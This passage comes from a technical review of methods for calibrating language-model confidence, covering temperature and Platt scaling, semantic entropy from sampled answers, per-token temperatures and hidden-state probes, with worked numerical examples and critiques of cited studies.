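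A hundred answers give only a rough estimate of the temperature. The range within one standard error of the best fit is about 1.6 to 2.8, which would change a raw probability of 0.9 to anything from 0.80 to 0.68. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the range narrows to between 1.9 and 2.3.

### What a temperature cannot change

When there are only two outcomes, two limits follow directly from the formula $\sigma(\ell/T)$.

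If one answer has higher log-odds than another, $\ell_i > \ell_j$, then $\ell_i/T > \ell_j/T$ because $T$ is positive, and $\sigma(\ell_i/T) > \sigma(\ell_j/T)$ because $\sigma$ is increasing. No temperature changes the order of any pair, so AUROC stays the same. Dividing by $T$ also does not change the sign of $\ell$. A score above 0.5 has positive log-odds, so it stays above 0.5 at every temperature, and a score below 0.5 likewise stays below.

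Luo and colleagues wanted a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of the model's MedQA answers would be right. Even the strictest threshold, a stated confidence of 1.0, reached only 66.6% accuracy on the validation questions. Temperature scaling lowered the strictest threshold to 0.62 but kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so the threshold selected the same answers and accuracy did not change.

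The 0.5 line matters most on hard questions. Suppose only 10 of the 40 answers in the lower group had been right, an accuracy of 0.25. Their raw score of 0.6 should fall to 0.25, but a temperature can only lower it to near 0.5. The fitted temperature of 2.4 lowers their score to 0.54 and the upper group's to 0.71, which is below that group's accuracy of 0.75. The ECE is still 0.14. The open conjectures in geometric analysis are a real example. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself at least a 50% chance on every one and solved about 10%, so the best temperature would be infinite, which would make every score 0.5.

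A similar problem arises when the model answers a yes/no question itself. Its confidence is then the larger of the two probabilities, which is never below 0.5. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, and rescaled the saved "yes" and "no" logits of two of them over a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures lowered the calibration error and Brier score of Gemma-4-31B, which was overconfident, but had less effect on Qwen2.5-72B. AUROC hardly changed for either model. Raising the temperature reduced the models' confidence in their wrong answers but did not correct them.

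With three or more options, part of the argument fails. Within a question, the order of the logits is fixed, so the chosen answer and the accuracy never change. Across questions, the ranking can. Let $g_k$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another option $k$. The confidence in the chosen answer is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_k e^{-g_k/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the other options. With two options there is a single gap, and the question with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every $T$. With more options, the result depends on how the gaps are distributed. For example:

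| Probabilities of the four options | Top option at $T = 1$ | Top option at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The order reverses because the first question has three moderately plausible alternatives, which all gain probability at a higher temperature, while the second has only one serious alternative. A temperature can therefore slightly raise or lower AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but not for P(True), a probe or a stated confidence.

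### Adding an offset or a free curve

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number $a$ and adds an offset $b$:

$$\sigma(a\ell + b)$$

The fit again minimises NLL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. The offset $b$ moves every score up or down, so scores can cross 0.5. In the harder version of the example, where the lower group is right a quarter of the time, Platt scaling gives $a \approx 1.23$ and $b \approx -1.60$, which maps 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.6 to 0.25 with no error left. The slope is above 1, so it spreads the log-odds apart, and the negative offset shifts them down. The fitted temperature of 2.4 had squeezed them together, because that was the only way to lower the scores without an offset.

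Platt scaling preserves the ranking if $a$ is positive and reverses it if $a$ is negative. Reversing it occasionally helps. For the smaller models that Kumar and colleagues tested, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.36, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Reversing those scores would raise the average to 0.64. But whether reversal helps may well depend on the mix of questions, so relying on it with a new set would be risky.

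Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function of the score instead of a formula, choosing the one with the smallest squared error against the grades. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scored group has the higher accuracy. If five answers in rising order of score have the grades 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order. Merging them gives confidences of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

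This small example also shows a weakness of the method, because two correct answers with the highest scores were enough to produce a confidence of 1, and a single later mistake at that confidence would make the NLL infinite. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but it needs many more graded answers than a method with one or two parameters. It also creates ties, such as the two scores of 0.5, which can change AUROC slightly.

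*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) argues that temperature scaling is of limited help when the scores start out badly calibrated, and favors Venn–Abers predictors. These fit isotonic regression twice for each new answer, once counting it as right and once as wrong. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so applying a temperature first doesn't change the result.

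Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to questions with more than two options. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds an offset for each option, which takes 20 parameters for four options. Vector scaling, a compromise between matrix and temperature scaling, gives each option its own multiplier and offset, which takes eight. An offset for each option could correct a model that favours option A, but it could also change which answer the model gives. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this linear family that never changes the chosen answer.

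For yes/no scores, a reasonable approach is to fit a temperature first, then check accuracy among the answers that score just above 0.5. If that accuracy is well below 50%, the scores need an offset.

### From image classifiers to question answering

According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the multiplier $1/T$ in 1958 to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. A fitted multiplier below 1 meant that the probabilities varied too much.

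Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made temperature scaling a standard tool with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared a small, older image classifier with five layers to a modern one with 110. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the modern network was more accurate but much too confident. Their explanation is that late in training, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more certain. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on those images got worse. They then compared several corrections on image and document classifiers, and a single temperature was often the best.

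*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2021) applied temperature scaling to question answering. Its main model was UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 with 3 billion parameters. Each question came with a list of candidate answers, often several words long. The researchers used the log-probability of each whole candidate as its logit and normalised over the list. On their hardest multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.144 to 0.075. A decision-tree method that also used the question's length and the model's uncertainty about the question's wording reduced it to 0.088. These figures cover every candidate, not just the chosen one, so they aren't comparable with most later ones.

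The gain was much smaller, from 0.114 to 0.107, when the candidates were phrases taken from a passage. Lists of these phrases contain near-duplicates, such as "public official" and "public officials", which compete for the same probability. Jiang and colleagues left out freely written answers because they had no reliable way to grade them.

### Why a temperature fitted on one dataset misfits another

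A temperature is fitted to the gap between a model's scores and its accuracy on one set of questions. On an easier set, the same scores may already match the accuracy. Suppose we test the model from the 100-answer example on a dataset where answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time and those scored 0.6 are right 60% of the time. The raw scores now have an ECE of zero, but applying the old temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.55 and raises the ECE to 0.11.

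Jiang and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they fitted the temperature on one group of multiple-choice datasets and tested it on another. When they combined temperature scaling with their other methods, the fitted value was 1.35, but the best value for the test datasets was 1.13, so the confidences were too flat. With the 11-billion-parameter version of the model, the fitted temperature raised ECE on the test datasets very slightly, from 0.034 to 0.036.

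In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report larger failures. They measured the ECE of four models tuned on human preferences, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks. They fitted one temperature on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, and another on 1,000 multiple-choice questions of the same kind as the test.

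| Model | Raw ECE | $T$ fitted on Alpaca | $T$ fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca left two models worse calibrated than no correction. For OLMo-2 it worked almost as well as the one fitted on matching data, and no one could have predicted from the raw scores which models would benefit. This is a severe test, since Alpaca differs from the test questions in both format and subject. Jin and colleagues use the result to argue for learning the adjustment during training instead. But with matching data, plain temperature scaling had a lower ECE on three of the four models than every training method they tried, including their own.

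### Predicting the temperature for a new task

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, address the case where a new task has questions but no graded answers. Thermometer is a small neural network that estimates the temperature from the language model's own hidden states. For each prompt it takes the final hidden state $h_n$, from which the model computes its logits, and outputs a positive number $\psi(h_n)$. The temperature for the task is the average over its $N$ prompts:

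$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(h_n)$$

Training requires labelled questions from many other tasks. Each step draws a batch of questions from one task, averages the network's outputs into a single temperature and computes the NLL of the correct answers at that temperature. It then adjusts the small network to reduce the loss, leaving the language model frozen. A penalty discourages extreme temperatures and mildly favours values near 1. Using the method slows the language model by about 0.5%.

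Shen and colleagues tested it with LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on the 57 subjects of MMLU, each time training on 56 subjects and testing on the one left out. They also tested it on MRQA, a group of datasets with free-text answers, where the temperature applied to the model's yes/no judgement of its own answer. The table gives the average ECE.

| Method | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.260 | 0.127 |
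| One temperature fitted on the other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted on the test task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

The last row is a bound on what a single temperature could achieve, since it uses labels that the other methods don't have. On MMLU, most of the improvement came from a shared temperature. Thermometer closed about 70% of the remaining gap to the bound and reduced the ECE of all 57 subjects. On MRQA, it closed only about 15% of the gap, and its advantage over the shared temperature was within the margin of error. The MRQA labels were also crude, because Shen and colleagues graded the answers by how many words they shared, in order, with the reference.

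On 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied collection, Thermometer and the shared temperature performed about equally with LLaMA-2-Chat. With FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer had the lower ECE on 20 of the 23. On MMLU, performance improved sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. A Thermometer trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, which saves computation when the target model is large.

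Giving each question its own temperature worked slightly worse than using one temperature averaged over the task. Separate temperatures could have been useful because they can change the ranking of yes/no scores, which a shared temperature cannot do.

Thermometer beat an ordinary fit only when a task had fewer than about 30 labelled questions. Grading 30 answers is a small job for most projects, so the method is mainly useful for services that keep receiving new, ungraded tasks. The evidence for that use is thin. LLaMA-2-Chat is several generations old, and Jin and colleagues did not test Thermometer, so it is unknown whether a predicted temperature would have avoided the failures they found with Llama-3.1 and Vicuna.

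## Applying a temperature to free-text answers

A temperature fitted to option letters or to a yes/no judgement rescales probabilities over a short, fixed list of outcomes, which a free-text answer doesn't have. One way to score a free-text answer is to rescale the probability of the finished string. Another is to change the temperature while the model writes, sample several answers and see how often they agree. The string's probability takes less compute, but it is a poor guide to correctness, and rescaling it doesn't help much.

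### "New York City", "NYC" and "Boston"

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1964 World's Fair. The right answer is New York City. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

| Answer | Token probabilities | String probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 0.40, 0.95, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| NYC | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Boston | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
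| San Francisco | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Other strings share the remaining 0.10. The two names for New York have a combined probability of 0.52, but the most probable string is "Boston", partly because the right answer's probability is split between several wordings, as with Canberra earlier. The full name's length also lowers its probability. If the model had been certain of "York" and "City" after writing "New", the full name would have kept the 0.40 probability of "New" and been more probable than "Boston".

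The geometric mean corrects for length, but words that are easy to predict, such as "York" after "New", raise it without being evidence about the fair. The two correct strings now score 0.67 and 0.22, and neither is close to 0.52. "San Francisco", which the model would write about one time in twenty, scores the same as "NYC".

This is the length-adjusted score that Kapoor and colleagues found to be a poor guide on MMLU without its answer options. They call it perplexity, but the formula they print is equivalent to the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

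$$\bigl(P(y_1 \mid x) \times \dots \times P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\bigr)^{1/n}$$

Perplexity is the inverse of this, so it goes down as the model becomes more confident. Across the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models and Mistral 7B, the score predicted correctness no better in the more capable models. Fitting a temperature to the string score could correct its average size, but would leave the answers ranked in the same order.

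### From sampled answers to a confidence score

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, apply the temperature to the tokens instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit one temperature $T$ for the model's next-token probabilities.
2. Sample ten answers to each question at that temperature.
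3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Turn the groups into a probability distribution over meanings, and answer with the most probable one.

The fit in step 1 differs from the ones used for multiple choice and yes/no scores, because it needs reference answers but no grades. It chooses the $T$ that gives the reference answer's tokens the highest probability:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; T)$$

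where $x$ is a question and $y$ its reference answer. A model that tends to write "NYC" pays a penalty when the reference is "New York City", so the fitted $T$ reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. Lamb and colleagues also tried a second loss, which flattens the distribution wherever the model's top token is wrong. They kept whichever version had the lowest Brier score on 2,000 validation questions, and that choice does need grades.

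For step 3 they use an entailment model, a small network that predicts whether one statement follows from another. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which uses the same kind of clustering, puts two answers in one group if the probability of entailment is above 0.5 in both directions. Both directions are needed because "New York City" entails "a city on the East Coast" but is not the same answer. Entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", so Lamb and colleagues first convert numbers and dates to a standard form. They also checked the groups for 100 questions, first with Claude 4.5 and then manually, and found 94% of them correct. Most of the errors were refusals to answer, which the entailment model had split into several groups because they were worded differently.

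Step 4 can be done by counting. If $C_i$ is one group and there are $m$ samples, its semantic confidence is

$$p_{\text{count}}(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{m}$$

The likelihood-based version weights each sample by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$:

$$p_{\text{lik}}(C_i) = \frac{s(C_i)}{\sum_j s(C_j)}, \qquad s(C_i) = \sum_{y \in C_i} p(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

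Suppose that ten samples for the World's Fair question are "New York City" three times, "NYC" twice, "Boston" four times and "San Francisco" once. Counting gives New York 0.5, Boston 0.4 and San Francisco 0.1. The likelihood-based scores are

$$3(0.67) + 2(0.22) = 2.46, \qquad 4(0.33) = 1.32, \qquad 0.22$$

which normalise to 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05. Either way the right answer now wins. The likelihood-based version gives it a larger lead, but partly because "New York City" is long and its later tokens are easy to predict. Counting has no such bias.

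Semantic entropy summarises the whole distribution in one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p(C_i)\ln p(C_i)$$

The entropy of the counts above is 0.94. Entropy can distinguish cases where the largest group has the same share. If five samples are New York and five are Boston, the entropy is 0.69. If five are New York and the other five are each a different city, it is 1.50. Entropy can rank answers, but it cannot be calibrated because it is not a probability.

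Both measures depend on the model giving different answers across samples when it is wrong. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero semantic entropy. If all ten samples are "Boston", the confidence in Boston is 1, even if that is wrong.

### How much the fitted temperature helped

Lamb and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 2,000 test questions from each of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, which gives the model a passage containing the answer. The prompts included worked examples to encourage short answers. The researchers ran each experiment four times.

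The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with count-based confidence. The error is the adaptive calibration error of the top group's confidence, and the AUROC measures how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. The comparison includes two fixed temperatures from earlier work, Platt scaling of the token logits, and adaptive temperature scaling, which predicts a separate temperature for each token.

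| Setting | TriviaQA error | TriviaQA AUROC | Natural Questions error | Natural Questions AUROC | SQuAD error | SQuAD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.308 | 0.766 | 0.487 | 0.693 | 0.051 | 0.569 |
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.165 | 0.834 | 0.319 | 0.749 | 0.050 | 0.666 |
| Platt scaling | 0.170 | 0.839 | 0.314 | 0.746 | 0.050 | 0.665 |
| Adaptive temperature | 0.204 | 0.843 | 0.315 | 0.759 | 0.056 | 0.579 |
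| One fitted $T$ | 0.080 | 0.853 | 0.155 | 0.769 | 0.058 | 0.780 |

The fitted temperatures were 1.80, 2.41 and 1.75. Compared with $T = 1$, the fitted temperature raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.766 to 0.853 and cut the calibration error by about three quarters.

The ranking of the two fixed temperatures is unexpected, though. A fitted value of 1.80 means the model was already too confident at $T = 1$. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes it more confident still, so 0.5 should have given the worst results in the table. Other studies also give reason to expect worse results at 0.5. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) reports that lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes uncertainty harder to estimate from samples, because the answers vary less. *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at 0.5 than at 1 in Mistral models.

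The most likely explanation is that the labels of the two rows are swapped, and the Ministral results support this. On TriviaQA, the fit returned exactly $T = 1.00$ for five of the seven confidence measures that Lamb and colleagues tried. The fitted results for those five should therefore match the row labelled $T = 1$, but for four of them the calibration error is within 0.001 of the row labelled $T = 0.5$. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the calibration errors at the two fixed settings are far apart on the count-based measure (0.175 and 0.062).

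If the labels are swapped, the gain over an unmodified Qwen is smaller. On TriviaQA, calibration error still halves, from 0.165 to 0.080, but AUROC rises only from 0.834 to 0.853.

The AUROC figures also have a weakness that doesn't depend on the labels. Each method answers with its own most probable group, so the methods are ranking different sets of answers. Lamb and colleagues also report a comparison that grades the greedy answer, which is the same at every temperature because temperature never changes the top token. On this fairer test, the fitted temperature beats the better fixed setting by 0.849 to 0.833 on TriviaQA, 0.758 to 0.749 on Natural Questions and 0.707 to 0.653 on SQuAD. The gains are small except on SQuAD.

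Fitting the temperature did not improve ranking in every case. For Ministral on Natural Questions, the AUROC of count-based confidence was 0.728 with the fitted temperature and 0.748 with the better fixed temperature, although its calibration error fell from 0.087 to 0.055.

The grading was also lenient. Lamb and colleagues sampled up to four answers from the top group and marked the group correct if any of them matched the reference. A higher temperature produces more varied wording, which gives a group more chances to match. Their automatic string matching agreed with an entailment-based check on 91% of answers in a test with Llama. The 9% disagreement is large compared with AUROC differences of one or two points.

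The comparison omits a baseline that takes less compute, which is to sample at $T = 1$ and rescale the top group's share with a temperature fitted to graded answers. This might remove much of the calibration error without changing how the model samples. It could not change how answers rank by confidence, so the gains in AUROC are the better argument for fitting the temperature to the tokens.

### Why these models needed a temperature above 1

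All the fitted temperatures were between 1.00 and 2.41. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning can break semantic calibration, typically by making models overconfident. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one also trained on human preferences. The version trained on preferences was much worse calibrated than the other two.

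Their explanation is that ordinary training penalises a model for wrong probabilities, while preference training does not. If a base model were 70% confident in answers that were right 60% of the time, it could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from them. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

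Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition because the model cannot predict its answer before working it out. On grade-school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but had only a small lead over the others. Such a model would need a temperature below 1. Lamb and colleagues tested neither base models nor long reasoning, so their results don't show what range of temperatures would suit either.

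### How a temperature can change the ranking

Unlike in the two-outcome case, a temperature can reorder the scores for free-text answers, because it changes which answers the model samples. In a simple example where each string is a single token, the model's most probable meaning has a probability of 0.80 on each of two questions.

| Top answer | Probabilities at $T = 1$ | Share at $T = 0.5$ | Share at $T = 1$ | Share at $T = 2$ |
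|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | One string at 0.80, four rivals at 0.05 each | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Right | Two phrasings at 0.40 each, one rival at 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Raising the temperature enough moves the right answer above the wrong one. A higher temperature raises the probability of meanings that have several phrasings and lowers it for those that have many low-probability alternatives.

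The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that right answers behave like the second row, so whether a higher temperature helps has to be tested. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives some indirect evidence from Qwen3-4B on AIME problems. On easy and medium problems, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities rose much faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in right ones. On hard problems, right solutions did not reliably have low entropy. This suggests that a higher temperature best separates right answers from wrong ones on questions the model can usually answer.

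The small number of samples also matters, because it produces ties. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.97 on another, all ten samples will usually agree on each question, and both answers will get a confidence of 1. A higher temperature breaks some of these ties by producing more disagreement. With greedy decoding, the low-temperature extreme, every answer has a confidence of 1, as Kapoor and colleagues note about their own, rather weak, sampling baseline.

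Ties may explain the pattern on SQuAD, where the models were right about 95% of the time. On this dataset, the fitted temperature gave Qwen its largest gain in ranking over the better fixed setting but made its calibration slightly worse. Llama's Brier score also got worse. It was 0.067, compared with 0.051 and 0.056 at the two fixed temperatures. A constant confidence equal to Llama's accuracy of 95.5% would have scored about 0.043. On such an easy dataset, the extra disagreement helps find the few errors but makes the model underconfident in many correct answers.

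### Temperature over a whole sequence

For a single choice, a higher temperature always spreads the probabilities out, but Mattei and Loureiro show that it can fail to do so for text. A well-behaved method for sequences would raise the probability of each complete string to the power $1/T$ and renormalise. This keeps the strings in the same order of probability but requires a sum over every possible string, so software applies $T$ separately at each token, which gives a different distribution.

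Their counterexample is a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 after a 1, but only 0.01 after a 0. Raising $T$ from 0.1 to 0.5 *lowers* the entropy of the two-token string from about 1.077 to 1.053. This happens because the first token is 1 about 60% of the time at $T = 0.1$ but 52% of the time at $T = 0.5$, so the model more often starts with a 0, after which the second token is nearly certain.

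Temperature can even change which string is most probable. At $T = 1$, "00" is the most probable, with a probability of 0.485, while "11" has a probability of 0.26. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of "11" approaches 1, because 1 is slightly more likely at each step.

The change in entropy is small in this example, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real language models. But it means that a higher temperature is not guaranteed to lower semantic confidence on every question. Anyone who fits $T$ should therefore test it on the sampled answers, even if it clearly improves the token probabilities.

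### One temperature or one for every token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the per-token method in the table. One extra transformer layer reads the model's final hidden states and predicts a temperature for each token. The temperature changes how confident the model is at each position but not the order of the candidate tokens. They trained the layer on a general collection of instructions and answers, with a loss that raises the probability of the correct token where the model's first choice was right and pushes towards a uniform distribution where it was wrong.

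In their tests, the method was far better than a single temperature. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, it reduced the ECE from 0.221 to 0.069, while a single temperature reduced it only to 0.187. They measured confidence in free-text answers as the average probability of the tokens in one answer. They did not test semantic confidence or report AUROC.

Both papers note that most tokens in an answer are filler, but they draw opposite conclusions. Xie and colleagues argue that a single temperature mostly fits the filler, so the few tokens that carry facts stay overconfident. Lamb and colleagues argue that a per-token method is flexible enough to lower its loss by fitting the filler, while a single temperature avoids this because it must suit the whole answer.

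The evidence for the second argument is incomplete. Lamb and colleagues report that the adaptive method often reached a training loss near zero, lower than the single temperature's, but did worse on semantic confidence. That is good evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't show that filler words caused it. Their prompts asked for only a short final answer, so there can't have been much filler to fit. A direct test would compare the predicted temperatures for filler and factual tokens, or refit the method on factual tokens alone.

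Differences in the fitting data may explain more of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature on general instructions, the kind of data that produced unreliable temperatures for Jin and colleagues. Lamb and colleagues fitted theirs on questions from the same dataset as the test questions.

The loss matters too. Xie and colleagues trained a single temperature with ordinary NLL and got an ECE of 0.270 on MMLU. Their adaptive method, which sets a temperature for each token, got 0.226 with the same loss and 0.125 with a different one. Changing the loss therefore reduced ECE more than using a temperature for each token did.

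Platt scaling gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and offset. Lamb and colleagues attribute its weak results to changes in how tokens rank, which could suppress an important word. But its results are almost identical to those in the row labelled $T = 0.5$. If that row actually shows the unmodified model, Platt scaling may have changed very little. The researchers tried only one learning rate for it, a tenth of the rate they used for the single temperature.

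When answers are short and the dataset has matching reference answers, the single temperature is the sensible default. It did better on semantic confidence in most of the comparisons and has only one number to fit. The evidence does not rule out that a per-token method could do better with better training.

### The cost of sampling

The temperature only has to be fitted once. Lamb and colleagues ran each fit on a single GPU and gave every method about 60,000 training questions per dataset, but fitting one parameter should take far fewer.

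Most of the extra computation is repeated for every new question. The model writes ten answers instead of one, and the entailment model compares 45 pairs of answers in both directions. The likelihood-based measure also needs another pass through the language model to score the samples. Writing the answers takes most of the time because the model produces them one token at a time, while the entailment model is small and can process many pairs together. In a test with Llama on Natural Questions, calibration improved with up to about ten samples but little beyond that, while AUROC hardly changed between 5 and 25. Someone who only needs a ranking could therefore use five samples and halve the computation.

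Count-based confidence needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with a commercial model that doesn't expose token probabilities but lets users set the temperature. Fitting the temperature requires those probabilities. Without them, one could try a few temperatures on graded questions and keep the one with the lowest Brier score.

Grouping answers by entailment also requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026) avoids that decision by representing the sampled answers as vectors. The method summarises the spread of the vectors with eigenvalues and applies the temperature to those instead of the token logits. The model still has to write several answers to each question.

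## Training a probe on hidden states

Measuring semantic confidence requires the model to generate about ten answers to each question. A probe needs at most one, because it predicts correctness from a hidden state that the model computes anyway.

### Fitting the probe

Training a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Run the frozen model on each training question and grade its answer as 1 or 0.
2. Store the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position.
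3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the grade from $h$.
4. Compare different layers, positions and penalties on separate validation questions, and keep the best.

The probe's confidence is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ has one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid function as in temperature scaling. The fit minimises the NLL on the graded answers plus an L2 penalty on large weights:

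$$\min_{w,b}\; \text{NLL}(w,b) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

This loss has a single minimum, so the result depends on $\lambda$ but not on the starting weights. Software often uses the inverse of $\lambda$, called $C$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. Xi and colleagues tried eleven values of $C$ and chose 0.005 for Qwen3-14B but 1.0 for Ministral-3-8B, so copying a value from another model is risky.

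The penalty applies equally to all weights, although some entries of a hidden state vary far more than others. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) therefore rescaled every entry to the same spread and compressed the vectors with principal component analysis before training.

The hidden states can come from running the model again on the finished text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that this gives the same states as the original run, because a token's state depends only on the text up to that token. The prompt must be identical in both runs. One state from Qwen3-14B takes about 10 kilobytes, so saving one state per answer for 10,000 answers takes about 100 megabytes per layer.

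For a hidden size of 4,096, the probe has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and one offset). LoRA at rank 8 adds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters to each 4,096-by-4,096 matrix it adapts. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers adds about 4.2 million parameters, roughly 1,000 times as many as the probe has. LoRA training must also run the whole language model at every step, while the probe trains on stored vectors.

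Three numbers are enough to show how a probe makes a prediction. Let $h = (0.8, -1.5, 2.0)$, $w = (0.5, -0.4, 0.3)$ and $b = -0.7$. Then

$$w \cdot h + b = 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.60 - 0.70 = 0.90, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.9}} = 0.71$$

A right answer adds 0.34 to the loss, and a wrong one adds 1.24. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $(p-y)h$, where $y$ is the grade, so a wrong answer would move the weights away from $h$ about two and a half times as far as a right answer would move them towards it.

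The offset has no penalty, so the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ must be zero at the best fit:

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 0$$

The probe's average confidence on the training answers therefore equals the model's accuracy on them. This gives the probe a sensible confidence scale from the start, but that scale depends on the model's accuracy on the training set.

### Which token to use

The earliest useful position is the last token of the question. Yang and colleagues used it because the probe then takes less compute than generating a single token, and its score is available before the model answers. A question-only probe gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it can't be used to choose between them.

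Kale compared probes applied before and after the answer on five open-weight models. Both used the hidden state at the last token of a prompt asking the model how confident it was. The third column of the table is for another probe that, like the before-answer probe, uses only the question. Kale trained it to reproduce the after-answer probe's scores instead of the grades.

| Domain | Before the answer (AUROC) | Before, trained on the later probe's scores (AUROC) | After the answer (AUROC) |
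|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Applying the probe after the model had answered, rather than before, improved the ranking in all three domains. The gain was smallest in mathematics, where one might expect working through the problem to help most. On factual questions, it also reduced the ECE from 0.161 to 0.104. Each score took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute.

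The intermediate method recovered much of the difference without extra computation per question. Kale also reports that it beat an ordinary question-only probe with as few as 25 training examples. That comparison is less fair than it looks, because the after-answer probe that supplied the 25 scores had trained on the full training split of roughly 1,000 graded answers. The method therefore needed far more grading than the ordinary probe did.

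For models that reason before they answer, a natural place to probe is between the reasoning and the final answer. Xi and colleagues compared seven positions, including the first and last tokens of the answer, the average over the answer and the confidence number that the model writes afterwards. Only the last token before the answer worked consistently across models, datasets and sampling temperatures, and it was always close to the best. By then the model has often already stated its answer in its reasoning, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports for GLM-4.7-Flash, so a probe at this position may have nearly as much information as one placed after the answer.

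Reasoning does not always improve a probe much. The same researchers trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. Their probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, roughly the same as the probe they finally chose, which also used the reasoning.

When a model answers without reasoning, the first token after the answer is a good place to read the hidden state for a probe. Kumaran and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B produces its verbalized confidence on trivia questions. On questions where the model reported high confidence, they replaced the hidden state at the line break after the answer with the state from a low-confidence question. The model's stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. The effect peaked around layer 26. Swapping in a state from another high-confidence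 question did not produce this drop, and neither did swaps one token later.

That experiment concerns the confidence a model states, which may differ from whether its answer is right, so it doesn't prove that the line break is the best position for a correctness probe. But it suggests that if the extraction code is off by one token, the probe's results could change.

### Which layer to use

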